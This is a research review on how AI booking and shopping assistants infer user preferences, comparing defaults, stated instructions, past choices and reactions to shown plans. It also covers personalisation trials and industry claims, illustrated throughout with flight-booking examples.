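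The 60% figure may overstate how inconsistent people are. Flights in the task lasted from 30 minutes to 20 hours and cost from $100 to $1,000. The researchers' method of turning ratings into weights meant that anyone who wanted a flight that was both short and cheap was treated as valuing an hour at about $23, $46 or $92. The traveller who values an hour at $150 could answer every question honestly, always choose the flight that suited them best, and still seem inconsistent.

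Defaults may also have worked better in this task than they would in real flight searches, because the task combined prices, durations and stops at random. One set contained a 30-minute flight with one stop for $190, and two flights of over ten hours with two stops for $460 and $640. An assistant could choose the first knowing only that people like cheap, short flights. Real travellers more often face a trade-off between price and convenience, because airlines usually charge more for convenience. Zijlstra and Faber found that connecting flights cost about 20% less than direct ones on average.

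### What an agent chooses when it knows nothing

An assistant that knows nothing about a user still has to choose something. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied what influences that choice. They gave agents built on 17 language models two similar products in an online shop and told them to put the better one in the cart. The researchers added *nudges* to the product pages, such as "This product is a best seller!", and sometimes made the ratings or prices equal. Thirty people chose between the same pairs of products, shown with their original ratings and prices.

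The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen, for four of the models and for people.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 13 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 75 | 31 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 | 37 | 56 |
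| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 | 1 | 10 |
| People | 5 | 9 | – | 10 | – |

Most of the agents seemed to follow rules in order of priority. They favoured the higher-rated product, and when the ratings were equal they usually favoured the cheaper one. When the prices were equal too, many followed the nudge or the order in which they saw the products. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the first product it saw, whatever the ratings and prices.

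The size of a difference in price or rating had little effect on agents' choices. In a separate test, agents were only modestly more likely to choose a product when the alternative cost twice as much, and a rating one point higher seldom produced a clear preference. A shopper might pay $1 more for a better-rated product but not $50 more. An agent that mainly checks which number is higher can't represent that trade-off.

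The comparison with people needs care because the small human averages may hide strong but different tastes. If half the participants preferred cheaper products and half preferred expensive ones, the average effect of price would be zero even if every individual cared a lot about it. Each row for a model, by contrast, describes one chooser making the same kind of decision many times. But if many shoppers delegated to the same model, that model's tastes would replace their varied ones. The models in the study are no longer current, and newer ones may behave differently.

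Telling the agent about the user didn't produce a balanced choice either. When Cherep and colleagues told it the user was on a tight budget, price dominated the decision and ratings mattered much less. They describe such statements as switches rather than fine adjustments. A traveller who mentions a budget to get a slightly cheaper flight might therefore get the cheapest one, however long it takes.

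### Who loses from a default

We can use the Dutch figures to estimate what a default would cost. Suppose flights A, B and C are priced in euros, and we add the transfer cost once to any flight with stops. The table shows the total cost to each of Moleman and colleagues' groups, with the lowest in bold.

| Flight booked | Price-sensitive (68%) | Time-sensitive (32%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | **€856** | €2,466 | €1,371 |
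| B for everyone | €1,062 | **€1,634** | **€1,245** |
| C for everyone | €910 | €2,127 | €1,300 |
| Each group's best flight | €856 | €1,634 | €1,105 |

Flight A is right for 68% of travellers and flight B for 32%, so booking A for everyone would score higher on a test that counts correct choices and gives all mistakes equal weight. But booking A for everyone loses an average of €126 more per traveller than booking B, because each time-sensitive traveller loses €832 by flying A, while each price-sensitive traveller loses €206 by flying B.

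Even the best default costs about €140 more per traveller than booking each group's best flight. That gap depends heavily on whether people would pay what they said in the survey. If all the amounts were half as large, A would be the best default, and knowing each traveller's group would save an average of only €29. A default may therefore be good enough for most bookings if people greatly overstated what they would pay, though the time-sensitive travellers would still bear the whole loss.

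A default works least well for people whose tastes differ most from its assumptions. They include holidaymakers who would pay a lot to save time, business travellers who have to watch their spending, and anyone who wants an unusual departure time. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) ask whether shared agents can serve varied users without disadvantaging minorities. They offer no new data on this question, but Qiu and colleagues provide some from simulations.

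Qiu and colleagues measured how far each simulated user's preferences were from a model's starting assumptions, on a scale from 0 to about 2. The untrained Gemma's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance. The version trained on the ideal assistant's guesses was about as accurate for users far from its own starting assumptions as for users close to them.

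## Whether people convey their preferences better by telling, choosing or reacting

An assistant can improve on a default only if it learns how a particular user's preferences differ from that default. Users can *tell* the assistant what they want by writing an instruction or answering questions, *choose* between options and let it learn from their picks, or *react* to options it shows them. Few studies compare these methods under the same conditions, and most of those that do measure prediction accuracy or a simulated user's acceptance. Only one experiment in this section, about posters, asked people weeks later how satisfied they were.

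### Lottery choices and written instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared telling with choosing. Their opening example is a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover, but the experiment used lotteries. Each of 267 American adults chose between two lotteries 13 times. A pair might offer a guaranteed sum or a good chance of a larger one. Participants then wrote an instruction for an AI that would later choose for them. They could see their earlier choices while they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute on it. After that, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries.

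The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to predict participants' new choices from either their earlier choices or their instruction. Participants had a reason to take care with both, because their bonus could depend on a lottery the AI picked for them.

| What the prediction was based on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instruction | 71% |
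| An instruction Claude wrote from all 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard economic model instead of Claude | **75%** |

Choices beat instructions by less than half a question per person, but the difference held on both easy and hard questions and is unlikely to be due to chance. Two choices were enough to match the instruction, as long as the questions were hard enough that people answered them differently.

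In the flight example, all three travellers would take a cheap non-stop flight over an expensive one with two stops, so that easy choice doesn't help identify who is booking. Two harder choices can identify the traveller, for example between A and C, then between a slower flight and a faster, more expensive one. The statement "I don't want to overpay, but I hate long trips" is less informative because it could come from the $80 traveller or the $150 one.

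### Why instructions written by an AI did better

Ellis and Huang conclude that instructions did worse mainly because people struggle to put their preferences into words. They had Claude read each person's 13 choices and write an instruction based on them. Claude's instructions predicted the new choices about as well as the original 13 did, so text can hold nearly all the useful information. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the ones people wrote. People more often used words such as "highest" and "chance", while Claude more often wrote about "expected value", the average payout. An instruction to go for the highest prize doesn't help when that prize is much less likely.

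However, Claude wrote its instructions from participants' choices, so they are another way of learning from choices. The instructions' success doesn't show that participants knew their preferences and merely described them badly, because some may not have known what rule they were following.

A test with a second model gives better evidence that wording matters. The instructions GPT-5.4 wrote after reading the same choices led to 71% accuracy, no better than people's. When GPT-5.4 used Claude's instructions, its accuracy rose to 74%.

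Some preferences are also harder to describe than others. Many people prefer a guaranteed $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. These preferences are inconsistent under standard economic theory, because the second pair only divides both chances by four. Ellis and Huang checked each person's first 13 choices for up to four inconsistencies of this kind. Each inconsistency was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 for choices. For people with no inconsistencies, the two methods were about equally accurate.

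### Whether people know which method suits them

Choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the remaining 27%. Participants also picked which method an AI should use for them. Among those without a tie, 56% picked the better method, which is not reliably better than chance. Always using choices would have been right for 62% of that group. Most participants picked the method they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong.

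This may make people look less self-aware than they are. The two sets of predictions differed on only a quarter of the new questions, or about three per person. Judging from the averages, the predictions based on choices were right in roughly 57% of those disagreements. For many people, a single lucky guess that they could not have foreseen could therefore decide which method counted as better.

When Ellis and Huang supplied both an instruction and past choices, and the two conflicted, Claude followed the instruction in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Claude usually followed the instruction even though instructions were slightly less accurate than past choices in this experiment.

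Lotteries differ from trips in several ways that could change the result. A lottery consists only of prizes and probabilities, and people's tastes in lotteries are similar enough that Claude was right 65% of the time without knowing anything about the person choosing. A flight has many more attributes. This could make instructions less informative, because there is more to put into words, and choices less informative, because each one reflects more preferences at once. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, while someone's next trip may be very different from their last. Travelers may have constraints that don't arise with lotteries, such as a visa restriction or a baby, which they can state in one sentence but which their past choices might never reveal.

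### Asking questions or showing plans

ReSHAPE also compares telling with reacting. Zhang and colleagues used four methods to revise the specifications of the same 88 trips, with the same language model each time. When a method involved the simulated traveller, the assistant again had ten units of feedback.

- *Asking about preferences.* The assistant asks about one attribute at a time, either which direction the traveller prefers or how much it matters.
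- *Working alone.* The assistant studies the options and revises the request without consulting the traveller.
- *Showing one plan.* The assistant shows a plan that the current specification rules out, hears what the traveller thinks, and revises the specification.
- *Showing a pair of plans.* The assistant guesses at a trade-off and designs two plans to test it. Each pair costs two units.

The results include the revised specification's *recall*, the share of acceptable plans that it admits, and its *precision*, the share of admitted plans that are acceptable. If 100 plans are acceptable to the traveller and the specification admits 310 plans, 44 of them acceptable, its recall is 44% and its precision is 14%. As before, borderline plans receive little weight.

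All figures in the table are percentages. Recall and precision are for Gemini 3.6 Flash as the assistant, and the last column shows results from the same test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The planner is the same throughout.

| Specification | Recall | Precision | Acceptable plans, Gemini | Acceptable plans, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request, no assistant | 1 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Asking about preferences | 10 | 15 | 22 | 14 |
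| Working alone | 23 | 7 | 19 | 19 |
| Showing one plan | 44 | 14 | 35 | 39 |
| Showing a pair of plans | 29 | 15 | 26 | 32 |
| Request plus the correct trade-off, no assistant | **54** | **27** | **55** | **55** |

With both models, showing plans that the request ruled out worked better than asking questions. It is less clear whether the assistant should show one plan or two. Single plans did better than pairs in the table, but with GPT-6 Luna as the planner, Gemini's pairs led to an acceptable plan on 40% of trips and its single plans on 34%.

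The specification has to let in acceptable plans (recall) and keep out bad ones (precision). The original request let in almost none of the acceptable plans, so the early gains came from raising recall. A single reaction doubled the original request's acceptance rate. After about four units of feedback, recall kept rising but acceptance did not, because the planner delivers only one plan and already had enough good ones to find. By then, the number of bad plans still let in was limiting acceptance. Showing one plan at a time achieved almost as much recall as the correct trade-off but only half the precision, and the traveller's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points lower.

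In a typical trip in the test, only about 0.06% of all possible plans were acceptable, so an assistant can easily end up with low precision. Suppose a traveller accepts a restaurant rated 3.3 because its meals are cheap. If the assistant responds by lowering the minimum rating for every restaurant, it also lets in many expensive bad ones. The correct revision lowers the minimum only for cheap restaurants. When the assistant showed single plans, it ended with a sensible trade-off of this form on 9% of trips. Showing pairs raised this to 32%, and on those trips the specifications were nearly as good as the reference ones.

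### Was the comparison fair to questions?

The 22% score for asking covers only a very limited kind of question. Zhang and colleagues told the assistant not to ask for exact limits or about trade-offs between attributes. It could ask whether the traveller cared about stops, but not whether they would pay $270 more to save three hours and a stop. The simulated traveller also answered without giving numbers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a well-designed question does worse than a plan.

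Assistants that were free to mix methods did about as well as those that had to show plans. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, their acceptance rates were 31% to 36%, compared with 35% for showing one plan. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they were 43% to 47%, compared with 39%. Yet showing plans made up only about a tenth of what these 14 assistants did, while asking questions and checking plans without the user made up three-quarters. Assistants that showed more plans outside the current specification tended to let more acceptable plans into it, but this may be because stronger models do both better.

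The simulated traveller also gives reactions an advantage because it always judges plans correctly against its exact preferences, whereas a person comparing two week-long itineraries may overlook a bad hotel. Zhang and colleagues argue that people discover what they would accept only when they see options, but the simulated traveller's preferences don't change when it sees a plan, so the test can't show how much people discover this way. It does show that a reaction to a plan can contain information that simple answers leave out.

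The researchers' check with 20 students at their university doesn't settle this either, because the students read a traveller's preferences on a page and never had to discover or express their own. When a plan outside the request made a trade-off the traveller should like, the students chose it 70% of the time, compared with 18% when it made the same sacrifice for something the traveller didn't care about. The simulated traveller's answers matched 76% of the students' choices, and the students disagreed with each other so often that no fixed set of answers could have matched more. The simulated traveller's judgements therefore seem to follow sensibly from its preferences.

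### The same goal in different words

People who know what they want may still differ in how well they instruct an AI. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* by giving all participants the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry, once as the buyer and once as the seller. The buyer could instead pay a dealer $22,000, and the seller could trade the car in for $18,000, so both gained from any price in between. Participants earned larger bonuses for larger gains and could run unlimited practice negotiations before submitting their instructions.

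The results varied at least as much as when people haggled with each other directly, even though differences in taste should not have affected them. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and a numerical summary of their written instructions explained 63%. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an AI "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

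Bargaining requires a strategy, and someone who writes a poor one may still know what they want. The study is therefore better evidence about skill than about hidden preferences. But skill matters for travel requests too, and choosing between two flights requires much less of it than writing a good instruction. Ellis and Huang similarly found that choices had less of an advantage over instructions among people who were more comfortable with AI.

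A good description can also mean different things to different readers. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a person write out their criteria for a flight and then rank the itineraries they liked best. The study did this for a trip from Chicago to New York, with 903 itineraries, and one from Ithaca to Reston, with 216. It also used the procedure for headphones and university exam timetables.

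Four other people then read the criteria and used a filtering and sorting tool to search for the best options. Some found excellent ones, but many of their top picks were not among the 11 to 16 options that the writer had ranked. With one writer per task and four readers, the study is too small to measure how often this happens, but it shows that a careful reader can work from detailed criteria and still choose something the writer wouldn't.

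LISTEN has a language model do the same job in two ways. In one, the model turns the criteria into a weight for each attribute, criticises the highest-scoring option and adjusts the weights. In the other, it picks a winner from each of several random batches, then picks the best of the winners. Both methods picked ranked options more consistently than the human readers did, although the best human picks were very good.

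The version with weights did best when simple weights could describe the person's taste. To measure this, Jovine and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the top-scoring option was one the person had ranked. This happened 34% of the time for the Reston flights but only 0.25% of the time for the New York flights. For headphones, removing strict requirements such as a budget limit raised the figure from 6% to 24%, and the version with weights improved too. This supports storing strict requirements separately from trade-offs.

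Some of the stated flight criteria would be hard to learn from travellers' choices. One traveller wanted to arrive early enough on a Friday to get a good night's sleep. An assistant might need to see many bookings to notice that pattern, and would still have to guess the reason.

### What people know about their own choices

To describe a preference accurately, people must also know what it is. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked why they chose something, they name a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would.

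One experiment they review shows that people may not notice their own opinions changing. Participants wrote an essay against their own opinion, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one. A traveller whose tastes have changed might not notice either.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people's explanations are sometimes right. They expected this when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, as the price of a flight is. A flight's position at the top of the search results is neither noticeable nor plausible as a cause, so a traveller who chose it partly for that reason would probably say they chose it because the price was good.

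The broad version of Nisbett and Wilson's claim has not held up well for choices between options with several attributes. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weights people said they had given each attribute with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across its studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly reported their whole method, including which shortcuts they took, two to three times as many as would by guessing. Decision scientists had expected people to know much less about their own weights. However, Nisbett and Wilson made an exception for noticeable, plausible causes, and listed attributes are causes of this kind.

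In Handa and colleagues' test of OPEN, people's rankings of features predicted their choices poorly, perhaps because a ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than another. In Ellis and Huang's study, participants' instructions were useful, but less so than their choices. Instructions raised accuracy by 6 points over knowing nothing, while choices raised it by 9.

### When explaining a preference changes it

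Asking people to explain their preferences might also lead them to make worse choices. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female students five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student could then take a poster home.

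Of the students who had not given reasons, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had. About 25 days later, the researchers reached 40 of the students by phone and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The students who had given reasons were less satisfied, though they had liked their choice just as much as the others when they made it.

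Wilson and colleagues think the students found it easier to explain what was good about a funny cat poster than about a Monet, so they chose by the reasons they had just written and later went back to seeing posters as they normally did. The effect was strongest among students who had taken few art courses.

The experiment is valuable because it followed a real choice for weeks, but it is small and there seems to be no direct replication. The evidence for the explanation is also weaker than the evidence for the main result. The least satisfied students were those who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster, but the researchers reached only six of them. The same laboratory had earlier found that giving reasons moved people's preferences for jams and college courses away from expert opinion. This supports the idea that explaining can change a preference, but it doesn't show that people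 were less happy with the result.

Wilson and colleagues didn't expect the problem to affect every choice. They suggest that people can easily explain why they like a can opener, because the plausible reasons are probably the real ones. Choosing a flight by its price, hours and stops seems more like choosing a can opener, while choosing a hotel for its atmosphere seems more like choosing the Monet. An assistant could therefore safely ask why someone needs a van, since the answer (three children and their luggage) is a fact, but it should be more careful about asking why they prefer one hotel to another. The researchers also cite evidence that people's attitudes aren't disrupted in this way when they focus on how they feel about something without explaining why.

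### When each method works best

Telling works best for things the traveller already knows and that past choices may never have shown, such as a visa restriction or a meeting that ends at five. It also suits preferences that depend on circumstances, like the early arrival on Fridays. It is worse at conveying how strong a preference is. For example, a traveller's statement that they dislike stops doesn't settle whether the assistant should book A or C.

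An assistant can learn those amounts from a person's choices if the options were close, it knows what the person turned down, and the next decision is similar. The bookings of a consultant who flies the same route every week may meet all three conditions. Those of a family that flies once a year probably don't, but the assistant could ask the family to choose between two made-up options instead of relying on old bookings.

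Reactions are most useful when a request rules out something the traveller would happily accept. However, the traveller must be present and willing to look at plans, and the assistant has to work out which feature of a plan persuaded them. Showing a second plan that changes only one attribute can help identify that feature.

An assistant could combine all of these in one booking. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest flight that lands before 6 p.m., and flights A, B and C all do. The assistant treats the landing time as fixed and shows flight C next to flight A. If the traveller picks C, it also offers B to find out whether they would pay still more to save time. The traveller has now asked for the cheapest flight but chosen a more expensive one. The assistant should follow the choice, because the traveller made it after seeing what the extra money would buy. But it should not ignore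 the 6 p.m. limit just because the traveller once booked a flight that landed at 8 p.m. None of these studies tested such a combination on real trips.

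## Whether personalising from surveys and memory makes users more satisfied

An assistant can get better at predicting what a traveller will choose without making the traveller happier. Suppose the $80 traveller spends half an hour on a questionnaire, and the assistant learns enough from it to book flight C instead of flight A. The traveller values C $23 more than A, but half an hour of their time is worth $40, and they may never notice that C is better. To find out whether personalisation satisfies people, researchers have to ask users of a personalised assistant how satisfied they are and compare their answers with those of people who used an ordinary one.

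### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), published in September, reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot on five consecutive days. The researchers registered their main questions in advance. Every participant first filled in an intake survey about their personality, life events, hobbies and circumstances, which took a median of 26 minutes. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots.

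- *No personalisation.* The chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next.
- *Memory.* The chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, which the researchers updated each day.
- *Survey.* The chatbot received a description of the person from the first day, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from their survey answers.

Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and covered a set relationship topic, such as personal boundaries or how to show appreciation. Participants rated the chatbot afterwards.

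People noticed the personalisation. The memory group rated the chatbot 0.80 points higher than the group without personalisation did on how well it knew them and tailored its replies, and the survey group rated it 0.94 points higher. But this hardly affected what they thought of the chatbot. The table shows how ratings changed with each further session, and how far the personalised groups differed from the group without personalisation at the first session. Statistically reliable differences between groups are in bold.

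| Rating | Change per session | Memory, difference at first session | Survey, difference at first session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | −0.05 | +0.11 |
| Competence | +0.14 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Appropriateness of replies | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Depth of own disclosures | +0.11 | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | **−0.34** | **−0.39** |

People came to think better of the chatbot because they kept using it. Perceived competence rose by 0.14 points a session, or more than half a point over the five days. The groups differed by 0.03 points or less at the start and did not diverge. Perceived usefulness also rose by 0.14 points a session, no faster with personalisation than without it.

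The trial's closest measures to satisfaction are usefulness, competence and appropriateness. The researchers wanted 380 people per group, which would have given them at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but they ended up with about 330. They could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

Both personalised groups did start out less willing to take advice, but the survey group's willingness rose faster than the other groups', closing about half the gap by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too early can feel intrusive. However, the memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on during the first day, and its users were almost as reluctant as the survey group. The reluctance may have come from the instructions on how to personalise, which only these two chatbots received.

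Memory also seemed to make people reveal more. The number of facts, experiences, feelings and opinions they disclosed rose in every group, but fastest in the group with memory. That group averaged 3.34, compared with 3.04 without personalisation, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The memory group did not describe its conversations as deeper or more intimate, so people may not have noticed that they were sharing more.

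These results on advice and counted disclosures were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests they ran. They did make that correction for another result: after five days, the survey group was more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the group without personalisation, whose comfort with doing so had fallen.

### What carries over to booking

Repeated use probably affects ratings of travel-booking assistants too. If a travel company adds memory to its assistant and sees ratings rise over customers' next five bookings, the customers may simply have got used to the assistant. The company would need to keep some customers on the old version to find out whether memory caused the rise.

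Personalisation did little for relationship advice, but it might do more for a booking. Someone who talks for 15 minutes about a strained friendship tells the chatbot most of what it needs to know, so a profile adds little, whereas a traveller who types "cheapest flight" tells it almost nothing. For the traveller who values an hour at $150, a profile that records this could prevent a $428 mistake. However, the trial's intake survey asked about the person's life in general, and answers about personality may not help much with a booking. People may also react differently to personalisation when booking, since "non-stop, as usual?" is less intrusive than a remark about their marriage.

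Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, tested a task closer to travel booking. Thirty-three people bought cinema tickets through an assistant, choosing a film, then a cinema, date, time and seat. A language model picked out preferences from what they typed or said, and recorded whether each was hard ("must") or soft ("prefer") and which steps it applied to. The assistant then sorted, filtered or highlighted the options. If an early choice had ruled out something the person wanted, it suggested which step to go back to.

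When people used the assistant with a memory, their bookings left fewer hard preferences unmet than with an ordinary version. They also made fewer choices along the way that went against what they had said they wanted. They were not reliably faster or more likely to complete the task. The researchers had given them the requirements, such as a child-friendly film on Saturday for three people at the nearest cinema. The results show that a memory can help people stick to a list of preferences, but not that it would make them happier with a film they chose for themselves.

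### An assistant trained on 1,000 simulated people

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) describes an assistant that offers help without being asked, and so has to judge when an interruption is welcome. The researchers took 1,000 fictional people from a dataset based on US census statistics, and had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each one and react to an assistant's offers of help. They used the resulting examples, about 100,000, to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The examples covered five kinds of preference: timing, priorities, how much the assistant may do without asking, style, and adapting to the situation.

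The assistant then adapts to its actual user without further training. When the user rejects an offer and explains what they wanted instead, it compares the model's internal activity on the two pieces of text:

*direction = average activity for what the user wanted − average activity for what the user rejected*

It keeps a separate direction for each of the five kinds of preference and adds these directions to the model's activity when the model writes later replies. Repeated complaints about one kind of preference strengthen its direction, which fades without recent feedback.

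Xuan and colleagues first tested the assistant on simulated users, but the scores depended heavily on which model played the user. On a scale from 0 to 1, its interaction quality averaged 0.92 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.

Next, 34 real people read short illustrated stories about everyday situations, each with one reply from the personalised assistant and one from an ordinary assistant. Each person judged ten pairs, and the group preferred the personalised reply in 62% of comparisons. But the replies seem to have been personalised to the simulated people, about whom the participants knew nothing, so the result is weak evidence that knowing the user helps. The trained assistant may just have been more polite in general, which would make it a better default.

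Judging by their explanations, participants tended to care about the same qualities, such as timing, control and level of detail, but often wanted opposite things, much as some travellers want to leave early and others late.

The same 34 people then went through ten more situations with an assistant, rating it after each one. About a third had an assistant that adapted to their feedback, a third had one that never changed, and the rest had one that adapted only every other time. The researchers told participants that the study compared different "assistant personalities", to make them less likely to guess its purpose. The adaptive assistant got the highest average ratings for satisfaction, trust and comfort, and the one that adapted half the time generally scored between the other two.

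This comes closer to showing that personalisation satisfies people, because the assistant adapted to the participants themselves. But each group had only about 11 people, and Xuan and colleagues treat the results as descriptive. The "sessions" were also ten stories in one sitting. Part of the satisfaction may have come from seeing that feedback had an effect. Several people with the unchanging assistant said their ratings made no difference, and people responded well to visible adaptation even when the new behaviour wasn't quite right.

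### Which methods people prefer

A company can personalise an assistant by putting a profile of the user in the model's prompt or by training the model on users' ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in a study of 530 people from 52 countries, who two years earlier had rated chatbots' replies and written a few sentences about how they wanted AI to behave. For the new study, they talked to four versions of the Llama model side by side, without knowing which was which, about subjects such as their values and emotional wellbeing.

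One version had no extra training. A second was trained on all users' earlier ratings combined. A third had that training and also learned ten codes for each user, which the program placed before the conversation like extra words readable only by the model. The fourth had no extra training, but its prompt included a written profile of the user.

| Version | Chosen after one reply | Rating out of 100, compared with no extra training | Weekly price people would pay, compared with no extra training |
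|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with codes for each user | **31.8%** | **+5.8** | **+$0.43** |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| No extra training | 22.0% | – | – |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the benefit came from training on everyone's ratings. Adding what the model had learned about each individual raised scores by another 1.5 points out of 100 and made no reliable difference to which version people ranked first after a full conversation. A model that has learned what people generally like is a strong default, at least for conversation, where users don't have to choose between saving money and saving time.

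The version with a profile did worse than the one that had no information about the user, largely because its replies were shorter and people tended to prefer longer ones. Its replies averaged 262 characters at first, compared with 306 for the version without a profile and 355 for the trained ones. Once Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the profile no longer made a reliable difference to people's rankings. They also used small models and did little to refine the prompts, and they expect profiles to work better in leading models.

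The experiment also shows that behaviour can be a poor guide to what people like. The version that people spoke to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick among the four. When GPT-4o played the participants, it got the overall order of the four versions right but named the individual's favourite only 32% of the time.

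Kirk and colleagues then asked which methods of personalisation people found useful and comfortable, and which left them in control. Methods that rely on what users deliberately tell the system averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer things about them. People were happiest with stating preferences and rating replies, and least happy with the use of psychological traits or bodily responses. Chat history fell in between, because people found it useful but felt it gave them less control. The hotel guests in the Mews survey were also more willing to let AI use wishes they had supplied than information from social media.

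### Do AI-assisted travellers cancel less?

Some reports suggest that a travel company has measured satisfaction on real trips. Hospitality.today's *AI-assisted hotel bookings convert better* (2025) says that people who book through Booking Holdings' conversational tools buy more often, cancel less and are more satisfied. The headline of PYMNTS's *Booking Holdings Says Gen AI Tools Increase Conversions and Reduce Cancellations* credits the tools with the first two differences.

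The claim goes back to Booking Holdings' *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 28 October. An analyst asked about the company's work with OpenAI, and the chief financial officer, Ewout Steenbergen, listed what Booking was measuring: faster search, more purchases, fewer cancellations and higher satisfaction. He said Booking had "very early signals" and found them encouraging. His answer included no figures and did not describe a comparison group.

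Even with figures, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because customers choose whether to use the tools. Suppose travellers who have made up their minds cancel 10% of their bookings and undecided ones cancel 30%. If 80% of the people who use an AI tool have made up their minds, compared with 40% of everyone else, the tool's users will cancel 14% of bookings and the others 22%, even if the tool does nothing. If undecided travellers were instead more likely to use the tool, the comparison could hide a real benefit.

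On the same call, chief executive Glenn Fogel said that members of Booking's loyalty programme also cancel less than other customers. The programme may not be the reason, because people who travel often and plan firmly may be more likely to join. To measure the effect of an AI tool, Booking could offer it to a random half of its customers and compare that whole half, including those who ignored the tool, with the other half.

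Fewer cancellations would not prove that customers were more satisfied, either. Someone with a non-refundable booking may keep it reluctantly, and a guest who discovers on arrival that the room is noisy can no longer cancel.

### Who should narrow the list

Another claim in the travel industry is that people like AI to suggest ideas but are less satisfied when it narrows them down. Hong Kong Polytechnic University publicised research on this in February 2026, and Hospitality.today's *AI as travel inspiration, not final authority* (2026) summarised it two days later. The original paper is *ChatGPT for Trip Planning* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), in the *Journal of Travel Research*. Its experiments took place in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out.

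American adults imagined a trip to Hong Kong or Key West and saw a list of places or activities that ChatGPT had suggested. For some groups, ChatGPT then cut the list to three or four items. The table gives average satisfaction with the recommendations, on a scale from 1 to 7, for four of the five experiments.

| People in the experiment | Suggestions at first | What the comparison group did | Comparison group | ChatGPT narrowed the list |
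|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 15 or 30 | Saw the full list | **6.08** | 5.71 |
| 326 | 15 or 30 | Saw the full list | **5.99** | 5.73 |
| 315 | 16 | Saw the full list | **6.20** | 5.56 |
| (same experiment) | 8 | Saw the full list | 5.90 | 6.05 |
| 130 | 15 | Picked three themselves | **5.97** | 5.05 |

People were less satisfied when ChatGPT shortened a long list, but with only eight suggestions it made no reliable difference. The gap in satisfaction was largest when the comparison group picked their own three activities.

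None of this involved personalisation, because ChatGPT had no information about the participants and everyone in a group saw the same list. Someone who hates snorkelling could leave it out when picking their own three, but ChatGPT had no basis for doing the same. The finding is good evidence that an assistant should let people choose when it has no information about their tastes, but it doesn't show whether they would object to a shortlist from an assistant that had plenty.

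In the fifth experiment, when the suggestions came from an imaginary friend who knew Key West well, the 258 participants were about equally satisfied with their final decision whether the friend or they themselves had narrowed the list (5.99 and 6.12). When the suggestions came from ChatGPT, they were more satisfied if they had narrowed the list themselves (6.29 against 5.88). Shin and colleagues reason that people expect a friend to know their preferences. But the difference between the friend and ChatGPT results was only marginally significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that people treat the two differently.

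### What personalisation costs in effort and privacy

A survey takes time whether or not it improves the result. The 26 minutes people spent on DeepMind's intake survey would be worth about $9 to the $20 traveller, $35 to the $80 traveller and $65 to the $150 traveller. Knowing which of the three is asking saves an average of $111 on one booking if they are equally likely, but only about $13 if the assistant already treats the word "cheapest" as evidence of who is asking. In the second case, it would take several bookings to make up for the time spent on a survey of that length.

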